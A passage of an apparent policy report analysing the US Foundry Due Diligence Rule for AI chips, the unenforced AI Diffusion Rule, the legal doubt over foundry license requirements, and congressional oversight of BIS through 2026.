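The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule partly as a response to industry requests for clearer guidance on how to check a chip, made in comments on the earlier chip controls. BIS then invited comments on the new rule and received 15, according to its docket.

The most detailed objections available come from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue. It mostly asked for exemptions where it saw cost or delay without a security benefit, and it did not ask BIS to withdraw the foundry provisions.

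The association's broadest request would have freed chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors from the presumption. The association argued that these chips are far below the level that worries BIS and are unlikely to train AI models. That is true of a single chip, but a designer could put many small dies in one package, which is one of the workarounds the rule is meant to stop. The association seems to have anticipated this objection, because it offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as connections between dies. With that condition the request looks reasonable, and it would spare foundries from clearing many harmless chips.

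The case is even stronger for multi-project wafers, which let several customers share the cost of a wafer when they need only prototypes or a small production run. A batch usually yields a few hundred dies of each design, and the association complained of a "substantial regulatory burden" for each submission. Small designers probably have the most at stake, because a company that cannot afford a full run of wafers has few other ways to test a chip. The association suggested that if BIS insisted on some control, it should make an exception for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer on each shared run. Someone collecting prototypes a few hundred at a time would need thousands of orders to approach Huawei's estimated 2.9 million dies.

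The association also pointed out a timing problem. A foundry needs an approved OSAT's attestation before shipping dies to it, but the OSAT has not yet built the package, so it can attest only to the plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to drop the attestation requirement for dies going to an approved OSAT. That would remove some paperwork at little risk, since the presumption applies again when the OSAT ships the finished chip, and by then the OSAT can count what is in the package.

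Some of its other points were narrower:

- Foundries make test chips to check their own processes and may send them out for packaging before getting them back. The association wanted these exempted.
- Designs contain "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and are there to keep the layers of the chip even during manufacturing. The association wanted them left out of the count. This would matter only in close cases, because a count based on density and area takes no account of what the transistors do.
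- The rule does not settle whether an approved company's subsidiaries share its status. The association wanted them included, and argued that foreign competitors would otherwise take their business.

The association's last request was that, if BIS would not cover every subsidiary, it should at least let an approved parent attest for its packaging plants in D:5 countries. This is the riskiest of the requests, because BIS had refused to accept a foundry's count for packaging done there.

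In a member survey by the US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies doing business in China, 75% of respondents named due diligence as a main difficulty in complying with export controls, and 41% named delayed or unclear administrative processes. The survey covered export controls as a whole, so it is weak evidence about this rule. The council also complained that new rules leave companies too little time to adjust, which fits this rule because foundries had 15 days between publication and the compliance date.

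The rule was harder on small designers than on large ones. Apple and Nvidia were on the approved list from the first day. A start-up in Germany or Taiwan could remain an authorized designer, but it had to supply information for reports and would eventually need to apply for approval. A start-up in Singapore had to rely on a transistor count from the beginning and could use only approved packaging companies. BIS accepted this because it considered the risk of diversion through unfamiliar companies "not hypothetical". It said that Chinese and other buyers had persistently used intermediaries and shell companies to get around the controls.

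When BIS amended the note in April 2026, it changed only the dates and adopted none of the association's requests.

### Which lies the rule can catch

The rule would have stopped Sophgo's order, whatever Sophgo said about the chip. A Chinese company cannot be an approved or authorized designer, so TSMC would have needed a transistor count. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a 7-nanometer die of 650 square millimeters, the size assumed earlier for Huawei's die, would have about 65 billion transistors, more than twice the limit. TSMC would have had to apply for a license, which BIS would probably have refused.

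The same goes for a front company in Singapore or any other country outside the favored groups. Hiding its Chinese owner or inventing a harmless use for the chip doesn't change the transistor count. The rule also deals with a customer who orders dies just under the limit and plans to combine them later, because the count covers the whole package and has to come from a foundry or an approved OSAT.

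A front company in Taiwan, Japan or Germany has a much better chance. If it counts as an authorized designer, the foundry can accept its datasheet and doesn't need a transistor count. The foundry may notice that the company has no website or that someone else is paying its bills. BIS may notice from the quarterly reports that an unknown designer has ordered a million chips. Both depend on somebody spotting a suspicious pattern, as the older system did. A shell company with a real office, a few engineers and a plausible product could probably pass. The later requirement to apply for approval would make this harder, though the 180 days of authorization that come with an application might be long enough to get a large order made.

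The transistor limit itself can let some AI chips through. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit would be an advanced AI chip, which is surely right for ordinary products, but a designer could deliberately make an AI chip that stays under it. Huawei's die has a TPP of about 6,250, or 9.6 per square millimeter if it measures 650 square millimeters. The same design cut down to 290 square millimeters would have 29 billion transistors and a TPP of about 2,800. It would be under the transistor limit with or without HBM, but if it were meant for data centers it would still be a 3A090.a chip, because its TPP is above 1,600 and its performance density is above 5.92.

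Passing the count removes only the presumption. The chip would still fall under 3A090.a and still need a license for export to China, but the foundry would have lost its main warning that something was wrong. Each die would also have done less than half the work of the original, so Huawei would have needed more than twice as many dies, each in its own package, and more equipment to connect them.

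The rule also relies on BIS-approved companies to be honest. If an OSAT gives a false count or an approved designer falsifies a datasheet, the foundry is entitled to believe it. BIS can inspect these companies and remove them from the list, but the chips may already have shipped by then.

The rule also does not prevent smuggling after an honest sale. The presumption ends when the foundry or OSAT hands over the chip, so it has no effect on a distributor who buys genuine Nvidia processors and sends them to China. Other parts of the export regulations prohibit that, but enforcing them depends on tracking finished chips and servers, which a foundry cannot do.

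## The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule and the doubt it left (May 2025 to April 2026)

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule requires a foundry to treat a die it cannot clear as a restricted AI chip under 3A090.a. Whether the foundry then needs a license depends on where the die is going. For most of the world, the only license requirement came from a separate regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS published this AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, one day before the foundry rule. Four months later, under a new president, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

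### What the AI Diffusion Rule changed for foundries

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule concerned data centers. It limited how much AI computing power each country could import, set security standards for data center operators, and introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models. Two of its amendments affected foundries.

The main one rewrote the country-based license requirement for 3A090.a chips. Since October 2023, that requirement had covered only certain listed groups of countries. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to shipments "to or within any destination worldwide", in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The next paragraph of the regulations kept the old country list, but only for the weaker chips under 3A090.b. BIS explained that Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and that a worldwide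 requirement would let it examine any suspicious sale.

The other was the worldwide extension of US jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips, which made the EAR apply to a Taiwanese die bound for an independent company in Singapore.

BIS softened the worldwide requirement with license exceptions, and three of them could apply to a foundry's shipments:

- **Advanced Compute Manufacturing** covered chips going to private companies for development, production or storage. Neither the company nor its ultimate parent could be based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and the finished products had to go to customers outside those places. The shipper had to keep count of the chips entering and leaving each facility.
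- **Artificial Intelligence Authorization** covered buyers based in the United States or 18 friendly places, including Taiwan, Japan and Germany. The buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders without permission.
- **Low Processing Performance** covered small quantities going directly to buyers outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Each buyer could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year, which is about 4,300 dies like the one TSMC made for Huawei.

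After the foundry rule, only the small-quantity exception covered 3A090.a chips from a designer that was neither approved nor authorized. A Singaporean company in that position could get a few thousand powerful dies a year without a license, too few for a business like Huawei's.

The compliance dates are confusing, and they later became part of the argument. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply. The foundry rule's compliance date was January 31. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said that this date applied only to text the foundry rule itself revised, not to provisions other rules had added. Under that wording, foundries would also have had until May 15 to comply with the worldwide requirement, but BIS's February correction set their date at January 31. By mid-May, foundries had been subject to the requirement for more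 than three months, while other exporters had not yet had to comply.

### The announcement of May 13, 2025

Two days before the general compliance date, the Commerce Department announced "a rescission" of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had "instructed BIS enforcement officials not to enforce" the rule. It said BIS "plans to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission" and would issue a replacement "in the future", but gave no date for either.

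So the department had announced a repeal but had not carried it out. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) more carefully described the department as having "initiated" a rescission. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) used the same verb, and noted on May 16 that BIS had updated its press release. The update may explain the different wording, but a press release could not change the regulation.

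BIS's reasons were that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

These are mostly objections to restricting the sale of finished AI chips to friendly countries. The announcement did not mention foundries, unpackaged dies or the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. BIS was still concerned about diversion, because on the same day it issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and on protecting supply chains from diversion tactics. It may have overlooked that the foundry rule relied on a paragraph it had just told its officials to ignore.

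### What an exporter still risked

A federal regulation remains law until the agency publishes another regulation that amends or removes it. BIS could have done this quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts its rules from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect. But BIS took 18 months, formally repealing the rule in November 2026. Until then, under the text of § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), a 3A090.a chip still needed a license for every country.

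An exporter that ships without a required license still commits a violation, even if the agency has decided not to enforce the rule. The agency can reverse that decision, and the government generally has five years to bring a penalty case, so a later administration could pursue a June 2025 shipment until June 2030. Kessler addressed his instruction to BIS's enforcement officials, but the Justice Department handles criminal prosecutions.

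A company selling finished chips to a friendly country probably faced little risk. It could point to a public promise by the head of the agency and argue that punishing it would be unfair. A criminal case would be even harder to bring, because prosecutors would have to prove that the company broke the law willfully.

A foundry had a weaker defense because BIS could reply that its promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not cover the foundry rule. TSMC also had strong reason to be cautious because it was already under investigation over Sophgo. In his August 2026 letter, published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the foundry rule since it took effect.

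### Did the worldwide requirement still bind foundries?

There was little doubt about the presumption itself, because the AI Diffusion Rule had not created it. It was harder to tell what the presumption meant for a die going to a country outside the older list.

The argument that a foundry still needed a license starts with the preamble to the foundry rule. There, BIS wrote that the rule "imposes a broader license requirement" on foundries and OSATs, covering shipments to any destination. It cited § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which it said works "in conjunction with" the new note on the presumption. On this view, BIS imposed the requirement through the foundry rule and only borrowed the AI Diffusion Rule's wording, so declining to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not suspend the requirement.

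The dates support this argument. In May 2025, BIS said the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements "were set to come into effect on May 15". The foundries' requirement had applied since January 31, so it does not seem to be one of the future burdens that BIS wanted to prevent.

The argument that the requirement had lapsed in practice relies more on the regulatory text than on the preamble, which explains a rule but is not part of the regulations. The note on 3A090.a requires the foundry to presume that the chip is restricted and then comply with whatever requirements apply to such chips. The only country-based requirement for Singapore was in a paragraph written by the AI Diffusion Rule. The same rule extended US jurisdiction to a Taiwanese die going there. BIS had told its officials not to enforce that rule and had made no exception for foundries. If BIS meant to return to the position before January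 2025, the October 2023 country list applied again, and Singapore was not on it.

Early descriptions of the two rules do not make clear whether either rule alone was enough to keep the worldwide requirement in effect, or whether it needed both. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary from January, attributed the requirement to both rules together. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* likewise described them as working "in tandem".

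At least part of the disputed paragraph must have remained in effect. The AI Diffusion Rule had left the old country list in place only for 3A090.b chips. If officials had ignored the new paragraph and put nothing in its place, the country-based license requirement for the most powerful chips would have disappeared even for China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) plainly did not want. In January 2026, BIS made it easier to get a license for some chips going to China by amending review rules introduced in the AI Diffusion Rule. It also kept the presumption of denial for companies outside China with Chinese parents.

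BIS was therefore still using parts of a regulation it had said it would not enforce, without explaining which parts. Morrison Foerster later wrote that it had been unclear since May 2025 which elements remained valid.

The doubt also spread to sales of finished chips. The think tank FDD (2026) criticized the Commerce Department for failing to clarify whether a license requirement was still active after the department canceled the AI Diffusion Rule, and pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries. In guidance on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the license requirement covers those subsidiaries. Wise (2026) explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* that this requirement dated from November 2023, so BIS could confirm it without reviving any part of the AI Diffusion Rule.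 The foundries' worldwide requirement had no basis that predated the rule.

Outside experts disagreed about what this meant for foundries. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* stated that the foundry rule, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, remained in effect. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that foundries no longer had to apply heightened scrutiny, according to Quartz (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the foundry rule could remain in effect, with its presumption intact, and still not require a license for Singapore.

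The stronger reading of the law is that foundries still needed a license. BIS had told them in February 2025 that the worldwide requirement applied to them, and it did not withdraw that statement before repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. It is much harder to say whether BIS would have punished a foundry that disagreed.

### The extension of April 7, 2026

The best evidence of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) own view was its decision to extend a deadline. Authorized designers had until April 13, 2026 to apply for approved status. Six days before that date, BIS issued a final rule moving the deadline to December 31.

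BIS explained that designers needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers, in addition to the 33 on the original list. This planning suggests that BIS still considered the foundry rule to be in force. BIS also cited § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) when it described the rule, without saying that the paragraph had stopped applying.

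The extension also makes more sense if the worldwide requirement was still in force. If BIS had let the deadline pass, a German designer that had not applied would have lost its authorized status, and TSMC could no longer have relied on its datasheet. Under the worldwide requirement, TSMC would then have needed a license to send the designer a large chip, even one too slow to count as a restricted AI chip. The same would have happened to other designers across Europe and Asia, and BIS had good reason to prevent that.

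If the requirement had lapsed, missing the deadline would have mattered much less, because far fewer shipments would have depended on whether the designer was authorized. TSMC could have shipped the chip to Germany without a license either way. The extension would still have had some use, since authorized status would have helped when a die was going to a country on the older list, for example to a packaging plant in China.

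The extension is therefore strong evidence that BIS considered the presumption to be in force, and weaker evidence that it still expected foundries to get licenses for every destination. BIS did not say in the extension whether they needed to. It described the foundry rule as adding "certain presumptions", whereas in January 2025 it had described a broader license requirement. The new wording may only be shorthand, but BIS had had almost eleven months to clarify the point and could have done so in one sentence.

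### An order from Singapore

The doubt mattered most for front companies outside China. According to the Miami Herald, McGuire and other experts worried that such companies could order custom chips from TSMC for Chinese firms. In July 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee said chips might reach China through Singapore and Malaysia.

Suppose that in July 2025 a new chip design company in Singapore, secretly owned by a Chinese firm, orders 500,000 dies from TSMC. The design is the same as Huawei's, with a TPP of about 6,250 per die and an assumed 65 billion transistors, but the company describes it as a slow video processor. At the $172 per die implied by SemiAnalysis's estimates for Sophgo, the order is worth $86 million.

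TSMC cannot overcome the presumption, because the company is neither approved nor authorized and the die has too many transistors. TSMC must therefore treat the dies as 3A090.a chips.

*If the worldwide requirement still binds foundries,* TSMC needs a license to send the dies to Singapore, or even to hand them to a packaging company in Taiwan. The small-quantity exception could cover less than 1% of the order. To use the exception, the company would have to certify that it met the conditions, and TSMC would have to send the certificate to BIS.

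A license application lets US officials investigate the company before the dies leave TSMC. They may ask why a slow video processor needs 65 billion transistors. If they find the Chinese owner, BIS will presumably refuse the license.

They might not find it. For countries such as Singapore, the AI Diffusion Rule set a presumption of approval for chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million per country from 2025 to 2027. The order comes to about 3.1 billion, roughly four times that allowance. But an order for 100,000 dies would total 625 million, and BIS might have approved it if the owner stayed hidden and Singapore had used little of its allowance. (This assumes that BIS would have applied the allowances at all, since they too belonged to the unenforced rule.)

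*If the requirement has lapsed,* TSMC would use the October 2023 country list, which does not include Singapore. BIS did not add Singapore to the countries needing a license until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. In 2025, TSMC would need a license only if it knew the customer had a Chinese parent. The EAR treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so TSMC could not ignore obvious signs. But if the Chinese parent had hidden its ownership well, TSMC could lawfully ship all 500,000 dies.

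BIS might never hear of the order, because the foundries' quarterly reports cover authorized designers and this company is not one. Red flag 19 would not apply either, because the company has no known Chinese parent. The Singaporean company would break US law when it sent the dies on to China, but by then TSMC would no longer have them.

For other customers ordering the same die, the two interpretations usually give the same result:

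| Customer and destination | If the worldwide requirement binds foundries | If it has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean designer with no known Chinese parent, shipped to Singapore | License needed | No license needed |
| Singaporean designer with a known Chinese parent, shipped to Singapore | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, presumption of denial |
| Chinese designer, shipped to China | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, presumption of denial |
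| Authorized German designer whose datasheet puts the chip below the limits, shipped to Germany | No license needed | No license needed |

The top row also includes honest start-ups. A real Singaporean company with a large but harmless chip would have to wait for a license if the worldwide requirement applied, but could take delivery without one if the requirement had lapsed. TSMC may be unable to tell that company from the front company.

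TSMC would have needed a license to supply PowerAIR in either case, because PowerAIR was on the Entity List. A new company with a different name and no visible connection to PowerAIR would not have been on the list.

If TSMC shipped the 500,000 dies without a license and the government later decided that the worldwide requirement had applied all along, the maximum civil penalty would be $172 million, twice the value of the order. TSMC therefore had good reason to apply for a license even while BIS stayed silent, but preventing another case like Sophgo's still depended on the foundry's caution.

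## New guidance and complaints from Congress (May to July 2026)

The doubt about the AI Diffusion Rule became a public argument a year after BIS stopped enforcing it. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the memo alleged that BIS's enforcement decisions had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced AI chips. On Sunday, May 31, BIS issued short guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The guidance did not mention foundries, and members of Congress spent much of the next two months asking BIS about that omission.

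### The guidance of May 31

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that exporters need a license to send AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever that company is located. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, former State Department official Chris McGuire gave the example of a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia.

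This requirement dated from November 2023, but for the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had merged it into the worldwide requirement. After BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied, and BIS now confirmed that it did.

BIS's answer is a little awkward because it cites § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the paragraph that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten. In effect, BIS said it would enforce the paragraph for buyers with Chinese parent companies and ignore it for everyone else.

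Under the guidance, BIS's non-enforcement policy covers the destination-based requirement unless the chips are for a company that is based in Macau or a D:5 country or has its ultimate parent there, with no exception for foundries. TSMC could therefore take the guidance as confirmation that BIS would not insist on a license for a die going to an independent company in Singapore. BIS may not have meant this, since it was answering questions about Chinese subsidiaries. But the guidance weakens the argument that foundries still needed a license for every destination, or at least that BIS would have punished them for shipping without one.

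The guidance makes the license requirement clear when a subsidiary discloses that it has a Chinese parent. For example, if Tencent's Malaysian subsidiary orders large AI dies from TSMC, TSMC needs a license even if the subsidiary understates the dies' speed, because the foundry rule's presumption still applies.

If the customer is a front company, the result depends on what TSMC can find out. CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advised exporters to analyze "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning who really owns the customer behind any intermediate companies. A Chinese firm can defeat that check by putting the shares in someone else's name.

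The company may also have no Chinese parent. A Singaporean businessman could own it outright and order dies for a Chinese client in return for a fee. Its headquarters and ultimate parent would both be in Singapore, so the guidance would not apply. TSMC would need a license only if it knew, or had deliberately avoided learning, that the dies were going on to China. The worldwide requirement would have covered this company as well.

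### Whether the gap had existed

BIS maintained that it had never stopped requiring licenses for Chinese subsidiaries, so there had been no gap to close. But *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some other administration officials worried that Chinese companies had legally bought servers with Nvidia's most advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad, and that they could have had AI chips made at TSMC in the same way. The think tank FDD went further in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), treating the guidance as evidence that American firms had made illicit sales.

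BIS has the stronger legal case. When it revised its license review policy in January 2026, it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which would have been pointless if sales to them needed no license. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also concluded that the May 2025 announcement had not changed any license requirement from before 2025. If that is right, the sales that worried officials were illegal, although a seller could cite BIS's announcement in its defense.

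The critics are probably right about what happened in practice. Greenberg Traurig described "industry-wide confusion" that could have led to inadvertent violations, and the guidance suggests that BIS expected to find some. In it, BIS reminded companies how to report their own violations and let "bona fide" data center operators keep using, storing and servicing the chips they had until further notice. The export regulations normally forbid a company to use or service an item it knows was exported illegally. BIS would have had little reason to offer this reprieve unless it thought some data centers already held such chips.

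Nobody has established how many chips were involved. Tom's Hardware relayed a claim of hundreds of thousands, while FDD wrote only of an "untold number". Tech Times said the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but BIS issued the guidance just over 12 months after the May 2025 announcement.

### What Banks and Kim asked for

The first complaints from Congress were about finished chips. On June 1, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticized the administration for potentially letting these chips reach Chinese subsidiaries and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to Alper (2026), in *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump*.

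A week later, Kim joined Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, in a letter about foundries. McGuire had pointed out that the guidance did not make clear whether BIS was enforcing the extra checks on orders to TSMC. The senators asked Kessler to deal directly with Chinese firms' subsidiaries that order custom chips. They argued that controls a company can get around by ordering from a foundry "offer no meaningful protection to American national security", Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reported. BIS and TSMC did not immediately comment, according to the Miami Herald.

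McGuire was worried about front companies, but the senators asked about subsidiaries, which the guidance already covered if they were open about their owners. BIS could have satisfied the senators' letter with one sentence confirming that the guidance applied to foundries, which would not have affected front companies with hidden owners.

BIS did not publish even that sentence. On June 17 it added *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), in which it answered a single question, confirming that the guidance covers products that contain restricted chips as well as the chips themselves.

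BIS first uploaded the file as "fdd-faqs", apparently short for "Foundry Due Diligence", and later renamed it "May-31-FAQ", according to a letter from Warren that the Senate Banking Committee published. Warren also cited a June 23 Politico Pro report headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". The original file name and the headline together suggest that BIS had drafted guidance for foundries and then decided not to issue it, though the name could be a clerical slip.

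### Chip sales to China and the suspended affiliates rule

By July, many members also distrusted BIS because of two decisions that had nothing to do with foundries.

The first came in January 2026, when BIS moved to case-by-case review of license applications for some chips bound for China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. The TPP limit is more than three times the estimated TPP of the die TSMC made for Huawei, which is roughly 6,250. BIS could therefore now license the sale of chips far more powerful than those it was trying to stop foundries from making for Chinese customers.

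The Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions to these sales:

- The exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has to confirm the chip's performance before export.
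- The buyer has to screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The change covers only exports from the United States. A chip shipped to China directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial.

BIS argued that the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions would keep China's computing power from exceeding that of the United States. It makes some sense to treat these sales differently from Sophgo's order, because BIS can count licensed chips, set conditions on them and stop approving them, whereas the diverted dies went into Huawei's own competing products without BIS's knowledge. But the argument depends on BIS keeping the quantities small. By July it had approved roughly $10 billion of licenses tied to the H200, according to Legis1, though few chips had shipped. *Even Limited Sales of High-End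 Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the think tank FDD, argued that even a small number posed a serious risk.

The second decision concerned companies on the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to unlisted companies at least half owned by them. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year. Legis1 tied the suspension to the agreement Presidents Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea. Under that agreement, China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The administration could therefore argue that it had suspended a rule only weeks old to protect American industry from a serious shortage.

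For AI chips, the Affiliates Rule would have added little to the requirement BIS confirmed in May 2026, because subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies already needed a license. It would have mattered more for ordinary chips. If an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company ordered a phone processor with 15 billion transistors, TSMC could overcome the presumption by counting the transistors, but under the Affiliates Rule it might still have needed a license because of the customer's owner. The rule would not have revealed a hidden owner, though.

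Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, reported that a May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi ended without new discussions of chip controls, which seemed to leave the Affiliates Rule to their next meeting. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the rule's suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027. The bureau gave no reason for the extension.

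### The House hearing of July 14

Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 to ask for more money. In his written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he said enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration wanted to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, its positions from 299 to 669, and the number of its officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65.

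As evidence that BIS had become tougher, he said its penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He also listed recent cases involving chipmaking equipment, design software, electronics and servers. None concerned chips made to order by a foundry, and he did not mention the inquiry into TSMC.

More officials abroad would help BIS check unfamiliar chip designers only if BIS knew which ones to check. The foundries' quarterly reports do not cover designers that are neither approved nor authorized, so a license application would be BIS's most reliable way to learn of such a designer's order before the dies left the foundry.

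Members of both parties were more interested in how BIS was using the powers it already had. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip with China. Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list. That is a weak answer on front companies, because newly formed ones will not be on it. BIS had stopped sales to PowerAIR by adding it to the list.

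Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee that oversees BIS, attacked the reprieve for data centers. He asked why the guidance let Chinese companies keep advanced Nvidia chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler said that companies without a license should report the violation themselves, but he did not say whether they could keep the chips. Huizenga called this answer "just a frickin' circle that you talk in".

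Another Republican, Young Kim of California, raised the possibility that Chinese companies were getting AI chips through foundries (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026). Kessler testified that a chipmaker that supplied advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. But a deceived foundry would not know that its customer was a front company. To protect against that, BIS would have had to say whether the foundry needed a license even before it knew about the deception. Warren later wrote that Kessler had not confirmed whether it did.

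Kessler also abandoned BIS's May 2025 promise to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. He told the committee that the rule was not "worth replacing", because it would have stymied the global AI ecosystem. He said there would be further regulation of chips and AI, but did not say what it would cover.

### Warren's demand for records

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, addressed foundries in a July 17 letter to Kessler, which her office released on July 23 with a press release, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She argued that BIS, by not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the license requirement it depended on. This is the less favorable of the two readings of the law, and she stated it with more certainty than the text supports, but the May 31 guidance had made it easier to defend.

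She invoked a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h)(2)(B)(i). It requires the Commerce Department to give a committee with the appropriate jurisdiction any information obtained under the export regulations, if the chairman or the senior minority member asks for it. Warren could therefore make the demand without any Republican's support. She gave BIS until August 7 to produce:

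- letters and opinions telling companies whether they needed licenses to sell AI chips to Chinese-owned buyers
- similar communications with foundries and packaging companies about the foundry rule
- license applications for chips covered by the foundry rule, with BIS's decisions on them
- any communication about whether the rule's license requirements remained in effect
- the foundries' quarterly reports and their vetting forms for authorized designers
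- drafts of the June 17 document, and any assessment of how the May 2025 announcement had affected the foundry rule.

The communications with foundries would be the most useful, since BIS may have told TSMC privately what it would not say in public. The license applications would show whether foundries kept seeking licenses for customers in places such as Singapore. Warren's legal claim is strongest for the applications and quarterly reports, because companies submitted them under the regulations. It is weaker for BIS's own drafts, which are hard to describe as information that BIS "obtained".

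On July 29 Warren sent Lutnick and Kessler a broader letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asking about staff losses, the Entity List and slow licensing. She wrote that BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. An honest start-up in Singapore would face that delay if its foundry had to apply for a license. The extra applications would add little to BIS's work, however. BIS had expected the foundry rule to produce 375 more a year, about 1% of the 30,500 it processed in 2025.

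BIS does not appear to have answered either letter publicly by early December 2026. It may have replied privately, because the same section of the law forbids the committee to disclose companies' confidential information unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be against the national interest.

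## Moolenaar's letter of August 6, 2026

Warren had given BIS until August 7 to hand over its records on the foundry rule. The day before that deadline, Moolenaar wrote to Kessler about the same problem but asked for much less: a public statement from BIS that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule was still in effect, and a briefing for his staff by the end of the month. The House Select Committee on China published his letter.

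### A Republican ally with a complaint

Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan, leads a committee that the House created in 2023 to examine competition with China. The committee can investigate, hold hearings and recommend policy, but it cannot send bills to the House floor.

He had complained about chip controls under presidents of both parties. In December 2024 he told Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, that there was "no national security justification" for loopholes in her department's latest chip rule. He also suggested that the industry might have too much influence over BIS, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* (2024). A year later he wrote to Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In January 2026, after BIS had eased those sales, Moolenaar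 (2026) warned that Chinese orders could use up memory chips that American customers needed, and asked for a briefing by January 25.

Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), helps explain his interest in foundries. He argued that progress in AI depends on total computing power rather than on the efficiency of each chip. By that standard, nearly three million dies from TSMC matter even if each Huawei processor is slower than Nvidia's best.

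Moolenaar was nevertheless an ally of the administration. In a television interview excerpted that November in the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026), he said he had been working to write Trump's China policies into law so they would outlast the administration. But he also asked why the Commerce Department had "so adamantly opposed" export controls and had not updated the Entity List for a year.

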